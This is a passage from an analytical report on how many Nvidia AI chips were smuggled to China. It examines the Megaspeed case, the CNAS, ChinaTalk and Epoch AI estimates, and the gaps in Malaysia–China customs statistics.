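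Nvidia's own statements are the main evidence that Megaspeed did store them. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said that it had inspected more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the products. In November 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that the company had "counted every one". Nvidia now says that it investigated and "debunked" the smuggling claims in 2025.

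Nvidia has released very little to support this. It has not said how many chips it found in the extra warehouses, and it declined to tell Bloomberg whether the number matched the gap. Without that number, "substantially" could mean 99% of the chips or 85%, and 85% would leave about 20,000 of the 136,000 chips unaccounted for.

Nvidia may also have based its audit on an incomplete list. It gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia used the same count for its audit, its staff could have found every machine on their list and still missed 50,000 chips, which would explain how Nvidia could report in mid-November that everything was in place. This is only a guess, because Nvidia has not published the list.

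The November shipment raises a similar doubt about how well Nvidia could track its chips. Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 and that the US government has since let it send parts and replacements. Yet 17,544 new GB300s reached Megaspeed five months into the ban. They may have come from a server maker that had bought them earlier, in which case the ban did not control where Nvidia's chips went.

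### The claim that Alice Huang's network moved 240,000 chips

The Information's two sources, who know Alice Huang, valued the shipments of 240,000 chips at $7.5 billion or more. The reports of the claim don't include the shipment dates or the chip models.

The figures imply about $31,000 a chip, which matches the cost of an even mix of H100s and B200s at the manufacturer's prices implied by Epoch's table. But anyone in the trade would know those prices, so the match does little to confirm the number of chips. That number is surprisingly large, at more than half of Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

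If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found really were in Southeast Asia, at most about 50,000 of the 240,000 can have come from Megaspeed's recorded imports. The other 190,000 or more must have gone through other companies, most of which nobody has identified. Adding Megaspeed's 50,000 to the 240,000 would give 290,000, but that total would count up to 50,000 chips twice if the two figures overlap. Until someone names the companies or the shipments, the 240,000 claim is better treated as a lead to investigate than added to a total.

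### The investigations in Washington and Singapore

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed on 16 November that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Justice took the lead after BIS agents interviewed Alice Huang that June. The agents carried out their check with Singaporean officers, apparently at the company's Singapore premises, so they can have learned little from it about servers in Malaysia.

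Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The superseding indictment of 8 December in the Supermicro case alleges that the defendants diverted servers for Megaspeed, among others. But those were Supermicro's servers, so the allegation may reveal little about chips that Megaspeed bought from Aivres.

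Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 for possible false declarations when buying servers. The fullest official account is the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Companies under investigation bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers were sent on from there. They asked the United States and the destination countries for records, and sought information from Supermicro, which gave only limited cooperation.

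In February 2026 the police concluded that they didn't have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, and barred her from returning to Singapore. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

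### What would an independent auditor need?

An auditor would have to start with the serial numbers of everything that Nvidia, Aivres and any other supplier sold to Megaspeed or affiliates such as Speedmatrix. They should check this list against customs records, because Nvidia's own count was too low. The list should cover individual chips as well as servers, since individual chips are much harder to trace once they are built into complete systems, as Tom's Hardware points out.

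With that list, the auditor could check a random sample of 300 chips instead of all 136,000. Megaspeed would fail to produce about 110 of the 300 if 50,000 chips were missing, but only about three if it still had 99% of the 136,000. The auditor should choose the sample, visit the sites without warning and read the serial numbers electronically from running machines, which would mean unpacking any boxed chips. A label on a case is weak evidence, because the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly moved labels onto dummy servers.

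Power records would provide a separate check. Dividing Grunewald's figure of more than 100 megawatts for the servers in the Supermicro case by Epoch's count of 80,000 chips gives at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would need at least 170 megawatts, and the 68.4 megawatts at its largest site could run about 55,000 of them. Electricity bills from the other sites would show roughly how many more chips were running, but not whether the rest were in storage or in China, because neither group would use power in Malaysia.

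The audit is harder now than in 2025. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres told its lenders that another cloud company, Zenlayer, had taken over all of Megaspeed's capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). It is unknown what happened to the servers there, so an auditor would also need sale and shipping documents, even for chips that Nvidia had already found.

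The auditor could also look for Megaspeed's chips in China by comparing their serial numbers with repair records, warranty databases and loan filings. One match would show that a chip had reached China. For the GB300 rack in Shanghai, a good starting point would be Gigabyte's invoice to the rack's first buyer.

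## How do researchers turn known cases into a total?

In October 2023, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* that smugglers could get thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year if Chinese buyers made a concerted effort. They expected hundreds in 2023. Their simulations ranged much more widely, from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, with even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

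In June 2025 the same researchers estimated a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, eleven times as many. Their method had barely changed, and a 2023 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had already modelled cloud companies as fronts for smuggling. But during 2024 reporters found brokers in China who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time, so the researchers raised their inputs to match.

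Two more estimates followed in the spring of 2026. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate in April was 660,000 H100e. ChinaTalk took its figure for 2024 from CNAS, and Epoch copied many of CNAS's inputs, so the rough agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

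All three use Monte Carlo simulation, a way of multiplying numbers that nobody knows exactly. The researcher gives each uncertain input a range and decides which values in it are more likely. A computer then picks a random value for each input, multiplies them and records the answer. ChinaTalk repeated this 200,000 times. Half of the answers lie below the median, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The repetition makes the arithmetic precise but adds no information about smuggling, so the answer will be wrong if the ranges are wrong.

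### Counting the sellers inside China

CNAS's main calculation multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. CNAS started from the 70 or so online sellers the Wall Street Journal had counted and assumed the true number could be half or double that, which gave a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors. Some sellers may have no chips or run several shops, while others may not advertise. For sales, CNAS used 17 to 1,000 chips a month per vendor, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

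We can reproduce the result by hand if both inputs follow a lognormal curve, a skewed curve on which a value above twice the median is as likely as one below half of it. The median of such a curve is the square root of its low end times its high end. That gives about 75 vendors selling about 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year. The same curves give a 90% interval of about 19,000 to 750,000, close to the 17,000 to 772,000 that Epoch lists for CNAS. (Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give 7,800 to 1.8 million, but both inputs are rarely extreme at once.)

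Most of the uncertainty is in the sales figure. CNAS's compilation of news reports suggests that an average vendor sells about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of the range it chose. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips. CNAS went higher because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because large professional smugglers may avoid reporters. That is reasonable, but it means about seven eighths of the median comes from a judgement about large sellers rather than from the average in the reports.

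Online listings offer a rough check. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese web forum, said how many chips they had in stock. The average was about 1,200 for those selling servers and 400 for those selling single cards. CNAS found 57 server listings and 75 card listings on three sites. If each listing represented the average stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips. But several sellers may advertise the same servers, some listings are probably fake, and stock on one day in December 2024 doesn't measure sales over a year. CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

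### What a few large vendors do to the total

The figure of 120,000 is an illustration, because multiplying medians does not generally give the median of the full simulation. The main reason is that a few vendors may sell far more than the rest. For example, the reseller Gate of the Era made almost $400 million in sales during the three-month ban on the H20. At the Financial Times's prices and Epoch's conversion, that is about 9,600 chips, or an annual rate of 38,000, which is about as many as 24 median vendors sell. If one of the 75 vendors sold at that rate, the mean would rise from 1,600 chips to about 2,100, but the median would still be 1,600.

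With CNAS's range for sales, the mean per vendor is even higher, at about 2,700 chips. Whether the total follows the mean or the median depends on how correlated the vendors' sales are. If each vendor's sales vary independently, nearly every simulated market of 75 vendors contains a few very large ones, and the total usually falls between 150,000 and 260,000 chips. If a single random draw sets the average for all vendors, very large vendors appear only when the whole market is large, so the median total stays at 120,000 chips and the 90% interval runs from about 21,000 to 650,000.

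CNAS used a single draw for the average. Epoch AI thought this made the range unrealistically wide and that treating vendors as fully independent would make it unrealistically narrow. Its model falls in between, with a random shock that moves the whole market and separate variation for each vendor. By the calculation above, the choice of how to model this variation can move the median by more than half, even with the same evidence about smuggling.

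Epoch then adds chips that never pass through the brokers, because some Chinese companies arrange their own imports. It assumes that brokers handle 82% of the total, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives about 145,000 chips, and using the ends of the interval gives 125,000 to 210,000. Epoch justifies this share by noting that resale is legal in China and that all the known smuggling cases involved middlemen. But the middlemen in the Supermicro case worked with a company that ordered billions of dollars' worth of servers and had no need for an online shop, so a reporter who counts shops could miss them.

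For 2025, Epoch widened its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also raised the ceiling on sales during the H20 ban to 40,000 chips a year per vendor, so that the model could include a seller as large as Gate of the Era. The middle of the new vendor range is about 63, lower than in 2024, so evidence of more sellers explains little of the estimated growth from 2024 to 2025. Most of the growth comes from the higher sales ceiling during the ban, the export-side cases and the arrival of faster chips.

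Epoch converts the Financial Times's total for the ban, $1 billion over three months, to about 44,000 H100e. Epoch's own median for 2025 is 480,000 H100e, or 120,000 in an average quarter, nearly three times as much. The two figures are compatible, because the newspaper said "over" $1 billion and could count only the sales it had evidence of. But the ban gave buyers an unusually strong reason to turn to smugglers, so those months may have been the trade's busiest, and if Epoch's median is right, reporters missed most of the sales.

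### Smuggling through cloud companies

The other smuggling route CNAS considered runs through real cloud companies that serve as fronts. CNAS assumed that there are one to ten of these companies, and that each buys 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sends 40% to 99% of them to China. If about three companies each bought 32,000 chips a year and diverted two thirds of them, 64,000 chips a year would go to China this way. At the top of all three ranges, the total would be almost a million.

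The route has little effect on CNAS's median because CNAS thought smugglers were unlikely to be using it on a large scale. CNAS gave a 75% chance that brokers were the only major route in 2024, a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes, and a 5% chance that its whole framework was wrong. If the allegations about the Supermicro servers and Megaspeed are true, 20% was too low, at least for 2025. Both cases involve a company in Southeast Asia that bought tens of thousands of chips under cover of a cloud business.

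Simply raising the 20% could count some chips twice, because the servers that a front company sends to China may end up with brokers CNAS has already counted. CNAS also warned that its approach tends to produce high totals, because it focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail.

### Scaling up the court cases

The other half of Epoch's estimate starts from its list of public allegations, which totals 282,000 H100e. Epoch first reduces this for chips that may never have reached China. At the midpoints of its ranges, it counts three quarters of the Supermicro servers, or about 106,000 H100e, and half of Megaspeed's missing chips, or about 55,000. The smaller cases add 28,000, for a total of about 190,000. Epoch also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%, which leaves roughly 150,000 H100e.

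The next step is to divide by the detection rate, the fraction of all smuggled chips that appears in public allegations. If a quarter of smuggled chips have come to light, the true total is four times the number alleged. The result depends heavily on this rate, and on how many of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China:

| Detection rate | Half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | None did | All did |
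|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.1 million | 2.0 million |
| 25% | 600,000 | 430,000 | 780,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 130,000 | 250,000 |

These figures are in H100e and are illustrations, for the same reason as before. Still, the column with half of the missing chips is close to Epoch's simulation, which gives a median of 530,000 for this method and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate across its range changes the total by a factor of eight, while the dispute over Megaspeed changes it by a factor of less than two.

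Epoch multiplies the number of H100e alleged to have reached China by 0.8 for accuracy and then by four for undetected smuggling, so each alleged H100e adds more than three to its estimate. Leaving Megaspeed out removes an expected 55,000 H100e from the list and about 170,000 from the result. The estimate would fall by the same amount if Megaspeed's missing chips were in servers already counted in the Supermicro case, which prosecutors' latest allegations make more plausible. Grunewald wrote in November 2026 that even 50,000 smuggled chips would be only a small part of the total, which is true of the chips themselves but understates their effect on Epoch's estimate.

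### Is a detection rate of 25% believable?

Epoch chose its detection rate by analogy with other crimes. It cites rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and considers these better analogies for chip smuggling than drug seizure rates. It argues that detection is easier than interception. Customs officers have to catch a shipment while it is moving, but investigators who catch a smuggler can find earlier shipments in the records. The Supermicro case fits this argument well, because one indictment covered two years of purchases.

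The analogy is weak because no data from the chip trade confirm or contradict the 25%. A tax authority can audit a random sample of taxpayers to learn how much its ordinary work misses, but nobody has done the equivalent for smuggled chips. The true rate may be lower than 25%, because many of the people who move chips live in countries where American investigators have little power, while tax evaders and fraudulent companies usually stay within reach of the authority that investigates them. But only a few companies supply advanced AI servers, and each large order leaves a trail of invoices, which suggests a higher rate.

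The detection rate also changes over time. Before the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases became public, the 28,000 H100e in the smaller cases would have given an estimate of about 90,000, using the same accuracy discount and a 25% detection rate. A 10% rate would have given about 220,000, still below the bottom of Epoch's present interval for the combined total. If Epoch's current median is right, public allegations at that time covered only about 4% of the chips, and an analyst who had used the detection rate for tax evasion would have badly underestimated the total with no way to tell.

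This happens because the known cases vary so much in size. When investigators find many small cases, each one changes the fraction found only slightly. But if there were eight operations as large as the Supermicro one and investigators had found two, the detection rate would be 25%. Finding a third operation would make the list half again as long, although the amount of smuggling would not have changed.

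The estimated total can depend heavily on how researchers treat new cases. For example, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* claims that her network moved 240,000 chips. Most were H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware, so together they amount to roughly 240,000 H100e. If the claim is true, the shipments took place before 2026, and none of the chips are already on Epoch's list, adding them would increase the list from 150,000 to about 340,000 H100e after the accuracy discount. At a fixed detection rate of 25%, the total would rise from 600,000 to almost 1.4 million H100e.

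But that jump would be a mistake if Epoch had already counted these chips among those it assumed were hidden. In that case, the total could stay at 600,000 while the detection rate rose from 25% to 57%. The best estimate probably lies between the two, since a very large hidden case is some evidence that there are others, but a single unconfirmed claim isn't enough to determine how far to adjust the estimate.

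ChinaTalk handled the Supermicro news more cautiously. It raised the lower bound of its simulation for 2025, and the median rose by 72,000 H100e, from 240,000 to 312,000. In the hand version of Epoch's calculation, the same case adds about 340,000 H100e across 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk treats most of the newly alleged chips as part of the smuggling it had already estimated, while Epoch treats them as a sample of a larger trade.

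### Two ranges for the same rate

Epoch's report gives the detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text, with a median of 25%, but as 10% to 60% in a footnote, with a median of 24.5%. The footnote's figures are consistent with a lognormal distribution, where the median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends (√(0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 0.245). The same formula gives a median of 28% for the main text's range.

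The published results fit the wider range better. Dividing 150,000 by 0.28 gives about 530,000 H100e, which matches the median Epoch reports for this half of its estimate. The narrower range would give about 610,000 and put the bottom of the interval around 230,000 instead of Epoch's 180,000. If Epoch used a lognormal curve, its simulation probably used the 10% to 80% range, and the footnote may be left over from an earlier draft. The difference is about 15% of the median, and it matters less than the doubt about whether a rate from tax evasion applies at all.

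### How Epoch combines the two methods

Epoch's estimate based on sellers in China is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its estimate based on court cases and press investigations is 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. When Epoch averages the two, it gives more weight to the second because indictments contain specific quantities. The result is the headline median of 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

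Epoch's median is surprisingly high. It exceeds the weighted average of the two medians, which would be about 600,000 if the export cases had 60% of the weight. The combined interval is also surprisingly narrow, because it is narrower relative to its median than either of the intervals that went into it.

Averaging random draws from the two methods raises the median and narrows the interval. When the export draw is at its median of 530,000 and the resale draw is at the top of its interval, the 60/40 average is about 1.24 million, 640,000 above the average of the medians. When the resale draw is at the bottom of its interval instead, the average is 410,000, only about 190,000 below. High draws pull the average up more than low draws pull it down, so the median rises. The interval narrows because an extreme draw from one method is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other.

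Combining two lognormal curves with weights of 60% and 40% gives a median of 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.5 million, which matches Epoch's published numbers almost exactly. This calculation assumes that the two methods' errors are independent. If both methods always erred in the same direction and to the same degree, the combined median would be 600,000 and the interval would run from 200,000 to 1.9 million.

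The truth must be somewhere between these extremes. Two separate measurements of the same quantity should make us more confident than one, so some narrowing is justified. But the same five broker cases appear on both of Epoch's lists, and the orders in those cases influenced the assumed sales per vendor. The Financial Times's evidence from the resale market probably includes some of the Supermicro servers. The two methods also rely on many of the same reporters. Because of these overlaps, the interval is probably too narrow, especially at the low end.

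The average also reduces the effect of any one case. If a reader thinks Megaspeed is innocent and leaves it out, the export method's median falls by almost 30%, to about 380,000 H100e. The resale method's median stays the same because it doesn't use Megaspeed's missing chips. With the 60/40 weights, Epoch's combined median falls by about a sixth, from 660,000 to about 560,000 H100e, and the interval becomes roughly 240,000 to 1.3 million.

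### Why the three totals differ

Epoch's comparison of the estimates shows that the gap is smaller in chips than in computing power. The figures are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Period and unit | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
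| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

Epoch's estimates are 24% to 30% higher than CNAS's for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025 when measured in chips, but about 54% higher when measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). The rest of the gap comes from the mix of chips. For 2024, Epoch assumes that about 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes about 67%. Most of the others were slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

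The evidence suggests that Blackwells made up a large share of the chips smuggled in 2025, but it doesn't show how large. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most popular and widely available model, and prosecutors say that the Supermicro defendants began diverting B200s in April. Both accounts cover the trade from the spring onwards, when Blackwells were new and sellers had most reason to talk about them. The chips in The Information's report were mostly older. If only a quarter of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, Epoch's 280,000 chips would equal about 385,000 H100e, roughly 100,000 fewer than if half were.

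ChinaTalk's total for both years is 452,000, but adding the H100e figures in the table for CNAS and ChinaTalk gives 415,000. The totals differ because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's rounded figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 and counted each one as a full H100, reasoning that smugglers would not bother with older models. The court cases and press reports include A100s, so Epoch's conversion of the CNAS figure is more realistic.

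ChinaTalk also gets its interval of 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e by simple addition, summing the low ends for 2024 and 2025 and then the high ends. This gives a proper 90% interval only if the two years are perfectly correlated, so that heavier smuggling than expected in 2024 always means heavier smuggling than expected in 2025. Some correlation is likely, because the same networks operated in both years and the same assumptions produced both estimates, but perfect correlation is unlikely. ChinaTalk's range for the total is therefore too wide on its own assumptions, whereas Epoch's is probably too narrow.

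For 2025 alone, ChinaTalk's highest value is only about three times its lowest, while Epoch's is nearly seven times its lowest. ChinaTalk says its results are "most definitely not to be taken as gospel", and its median moved by 30% after one news story. ChinaTalk's narrow range leaves little room for another case as large as the one in that story.

Epoch also publishes quarterly estimates. For 2024, it divided its annual figure according to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, which put 18% in the first quarter and 33% in the last. This rise comes from Epoch's assumption that smuggling followed supply, so it isn't evidence that smugglers became busier during the year or that any event changed their behaviour.

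### Code and revisions

CNAS published its simulation as an editable online notebook, and ChinaTalk published its code. Readers can therefore change a doubtful assumption and see the effect, for example by raising CNAS's 20% chance that smugglers used cloud companies as well as brokers. Readers can also get close to Epoch's headline figures by hand using the ranges in its report, although they have to infer the exact weights and the inconsistent detection rate.

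Epoch does not appear to have revised the estimate. In late November 2026, its list of work on the subject, *Geopolitics of AI*, still dated the estimate 29 April, while other entries showed later updates. The 660,000 therefore leaves out the Taiwanese indictments of August 2026 and the claim about 240,000 chips. It also predates a separate check, published by Juniewicz in September, that uses neither court cases nor brokers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

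## What do trade statistics reveal?

Juniewicz's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian customs records is an example of mirror statistics. A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in Malaysia's figures as an export and in China's as an import, so the two countries' totals for the same goods should roughly agree. For servers in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in exports to China. Juniewicz considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

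This calculation is a valuable check on the other methods because it doesn't rely on what brokers, prosecutors or reporters have said. But countries count trade by different rules, and lawful trade through Hong Kong could explain more than a third of the difference.

### Which customs codes cover AI servers?

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of product codes whose first six digits mean the same thing in almost every country. The system has no specific code for AI chips. Heading 8471 covers computers, including 8471.80 for units that don't fit elsewhere. Computer parts fall under 8473.30 and bare processors under 8542.31.

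Nvidia's products can be classified under any of these codes. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, says they usually fall under 8473.30. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, instead tracks AI chips under 8542.31 and servers under 8471.80. But 8542.31 also covers the processors in phones and cars, and world imports under that code came to $304 billion in 2023, compared with $35 billion under 8471.80. A few billion dollars' worth of smuggled chips would therefore stand out in the server data but not in the processor data.

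Customs heading 8471 covers both AI servers and laptops, but laptops have their own six-digit code, 8471.30, so analysts can exclude them. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* claims that customs codes can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, which is true only of the heading as a whole. Separating AI servers from ordinary ones is much harder.

National codes are more detailed than the six-digit international codes. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to pick out the ten-digit US codes for products that go into AI infrastructure, and found that these products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. The extra detail doesn't help with mirror statistics, because each country chooses its own digits after the sixth.

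### Could the gap be innocent?

Import figures usually include freight and insurance, while export figures leave them out, but this explains very little of the gap. Servers are so valuable for their weight that shipping adds only a few percent to the price, and even a 10% allowance would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion by $60 million.

A seller's markup could explain more of the gap. If Malaysian exporters declared servers at the manufacturer's price and Chinese importers declared the same servers at twice that price, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $1.2 billion in China's records. That would still leave $2.6 billion unexplained, and markups that large are typical of controlled chips rather than ordinary servers.

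The rules on origin are a more serious problem. China records imports by the country where the goods were made, even if they arrive from somewhere else. Malaysia records exports by destination, as far as the exporter knows it. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a Hong Kong trader who resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. The two countries' figures then differ even though both are correct.

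Server factories in Malaysia could explain why China imports many servers from there. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in the southern state of Johor in 2023, and Supermicro began shipping from a new plant there at the end of 2024, according to TrendForce (2025). But these factories alone can't explain why Malaysia's export figures are so much lower than China's import figures, because direct shipments to China appear in both countries' records.

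Customs figures on origin can easily mislead, as the trade in chipmaking equipment shows. An analyst in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* explains that China's imports of this equipment from Southeast Asia rose mainly because American companies had expanded their factories there. The three largest American toolmakers earned almost $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, far more than customs data by origin implied.

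Hong Kong could explain $1.2 billion of the gap if Malaysia's computer exports there continued at their 2023 rate for two years and were all servers bound for the mainland. In 2023 Malaysia exported $609 million in computers to Hong Kong, $681 million to Singapore and $463 million to China, according to OEC. The table subtracts each possible explanation in turn from China's $3.8 billion. Its chip counts assume that each chip sold for either $31,000, roughly the manufacturer's price for an even mix of H100s and B200s, or twice that.

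| Subtracted so far | Left over | Chips at $31,000 | Chips at $62,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's recorded exports to China | $3.2 billion | 103,000 | 52,000 |
| 10% for freight and insurance | $3.1 billion | 101,000 | 51,000 |
| All computers sent to Hong Kong | $1.9 billion | 62,000 | 31,000 |
| All computers sent to Singapore | $0.6 billion | 18,000 | 9,000 |

The last row is extreme because OEC's figures include laptops and disk drives as well as servers, and Hong Kong and Singapore keep some of their imports and send much of the rest to other countries. But Malaysia's exports may also have grown since 2023, so the Hong Kong row isn't a firm limit. Hong Kong publishes its re-exports by both origin and destination, so a researcher could check how many Malaysian servers it sent on to the mainland. Until someone does that, $2 billion to $3 billion is a more cautious reading than the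 full $3.2 billion. Some of the trade through Hong Kong may itself be smuggling, since US controls treat Hong Kong as part of China.

International guidelines exclude goods that only pass through a country from its trade statistics, so a server that spends two days in a Malaysian airport's free-trade zone on its way from Taiwan to China may never appear in Malaysia's figures. China should still record it as Taiwanese. Transit makes China's recorded imports from Malaysia exceed Malaysia's recorded exports to China only if the Chinese importer wrongly declares Malaysia as the origin, by mistake or deliberately. One possible reason to do so in spring 2025 was to avoid China's retaliatory tariffs on American goods.

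Customs officers in Malaysia and China may also classify the same machine differently. If Malaysian exporters list servers as parts and Chinese importers list them as computers, Malaysia's export data will show fewer servers and more parts than China's import data. Comparing computers, parts and processors together would correct for this, but Malaysia's semiconductor exports are so large that a $3 billion gap would be hard to see.

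Misclassification is also a smuggling method. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 servers that exporters had described as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Finding the missing servers under another code in Malaysia's export figures would therefore not show that the trade was lawful.

The remaining possibility is that the missing exports were ordinary servers. China's $3.8 billion surely includes many ordinary servers, but subtracting Malaysia's exports removes those that both countries recorded. An exporter has little reason to hide a shipment of ordinary servers. A Chinese importer, however, might overstate the value of one, because paying an inflated invoice is an old way to get money past China's capital controls. Part of the $3.8 billion would then reflect inflated prices rather than additional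 servers. Nobody has shown that this happened with servers from Malaysia, but customs totals alone can't rule it out.

### Why declare a server in China but not in Malaysia?

If the missing exports were smuggled chips, someone must have hidden the shipments in Malaysia and then declared them truthfully, or mostly so, to Chinese customs. This is plausible because importing an Nvidia server without a US licence breaks American law but not Chinese law. Hiding the server from Chinese customs would be a crime in China and would save very little money, because China charges no tariff on most computers and a business can usually reclaim the 13% value-added tax. The buyer also needs proper papers to put the server on its books or borrow against it, as the two companies at the Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang did.

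An exporter in Malaysia takes a risk by truthfully declaring that servers are going to China. It has usually promised the supplier that the servers will stay in Malaysia, and US investigators can ask for the customs form, which is written proof that the promise was false.

For the first 18 months of Epoch's two-year period, Malaysian law gave exporters less reason to hide a shipment, so their main motive for hiding one was fear of American law. As of June 2025, Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act didn't cover servers with Nvidia chips, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). On 14 July, Malaysia began to require a permit and 30 days' notice for exports of advanced American AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025).

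### How many smuggled chips would this be?

If all of the $3.2 billion represents smuggled AI servers, it equals roughly 52,000 to 103,000 chips. The price per chip is uncertain even for seized servers. Malaysia valued the 72 servers it seized in June at 52.9 million ringgit, or about $180,000 each. The 30 servers it seized in October come to about $407,000 each, based on the figures in Fortune. At eight chips per server, that is $22,000 a chip in June and $51,000 in October. $3.2 billion would buy 143,000 chips at the June price or 63,000 at the October price.

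If half of the chips are Blackwells, 52,000 to 103,000 chips equal about 90,000 to 180,000 H100e, or 14% to 27% of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The trade data therefore leave most of that estimate unconfirmed, and the rest of the chips would have to have come through other countries or escaped Chinese records. But the Malaysian gap makes very low totals harder to believe. Counting only explicit allegations that chips reached China gives about 42,000 H100e, and the gap alone would be at least twice that if smuggling explains all of it. Even if lawful trade through Hong Kong explains $1.2 billion of the gap, the remainder would still be more than 50,000 H100e.

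The gap should not be added to the total from court cases and press investigations, because it may include many of the same chips. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips cost about $1.7 billion. If they all went from Malaysia to China, they would account for about half of the gap at the price Megaspeed paid, and a larger share at Chinese resale prices.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Many observers had noticed the volume of chips entering Malaysia long before Epoch's comparison. Taiwanese trade data show $2.74 billion of graphics processors going there in April 2025, up 3,400% from 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. The January figure was $1.12 billion, eight times that of a year earlier. TrendForce (2025) puts the total for February to April at $5.33 billion, about an eighth of Nvidia's worldwide revenue in roughly the same three months.

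These numbers are bigger than the mirror gap but much weaker evidence of smuggling, since they show only that the goods arrived. At $31,000 a chip, $5.33 billion would buy about 172,000 chips. Running them would take at least 215 megawatts, based on the 1.25 kilowatts per chip implied by the Supermicro case. According to The Diplomat, Malaysia had about 1,300 megawatts of data-centre capacity in mid-2025 and another 3,000 under development. Thailand would have struggled to power the servers in the Supermicro case, but Malaysia could accommodate three months of record imports, though perhaps not immediately.

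Some of the imported chips may have been built into servers in Malaysia and lawfully exported, rather than used in Malaysian data centres. The United States was the biggest buyer of Malaysian computers in 2023. Supermicro's plant in Johor can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If each rack held four servers with eight chips each, the plant would need 160,000 chips a month at full capacity, nearly twice what Malaysia imported from Taiwan in April. Many racks hold no AI chips, and the plant may have run well below capacity, but a factory of this size could still use a large volume of imported chips.

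The timing also has several explanations. Tom's Hardware points out that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia began to accelerate right after the United States restricted AI chip exports to China. Smuggling would explain the increase, but so would demand from Chinese companies that wanted to rent chips in Malaysia. The April peak also fits a rush to buy before the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline in May.

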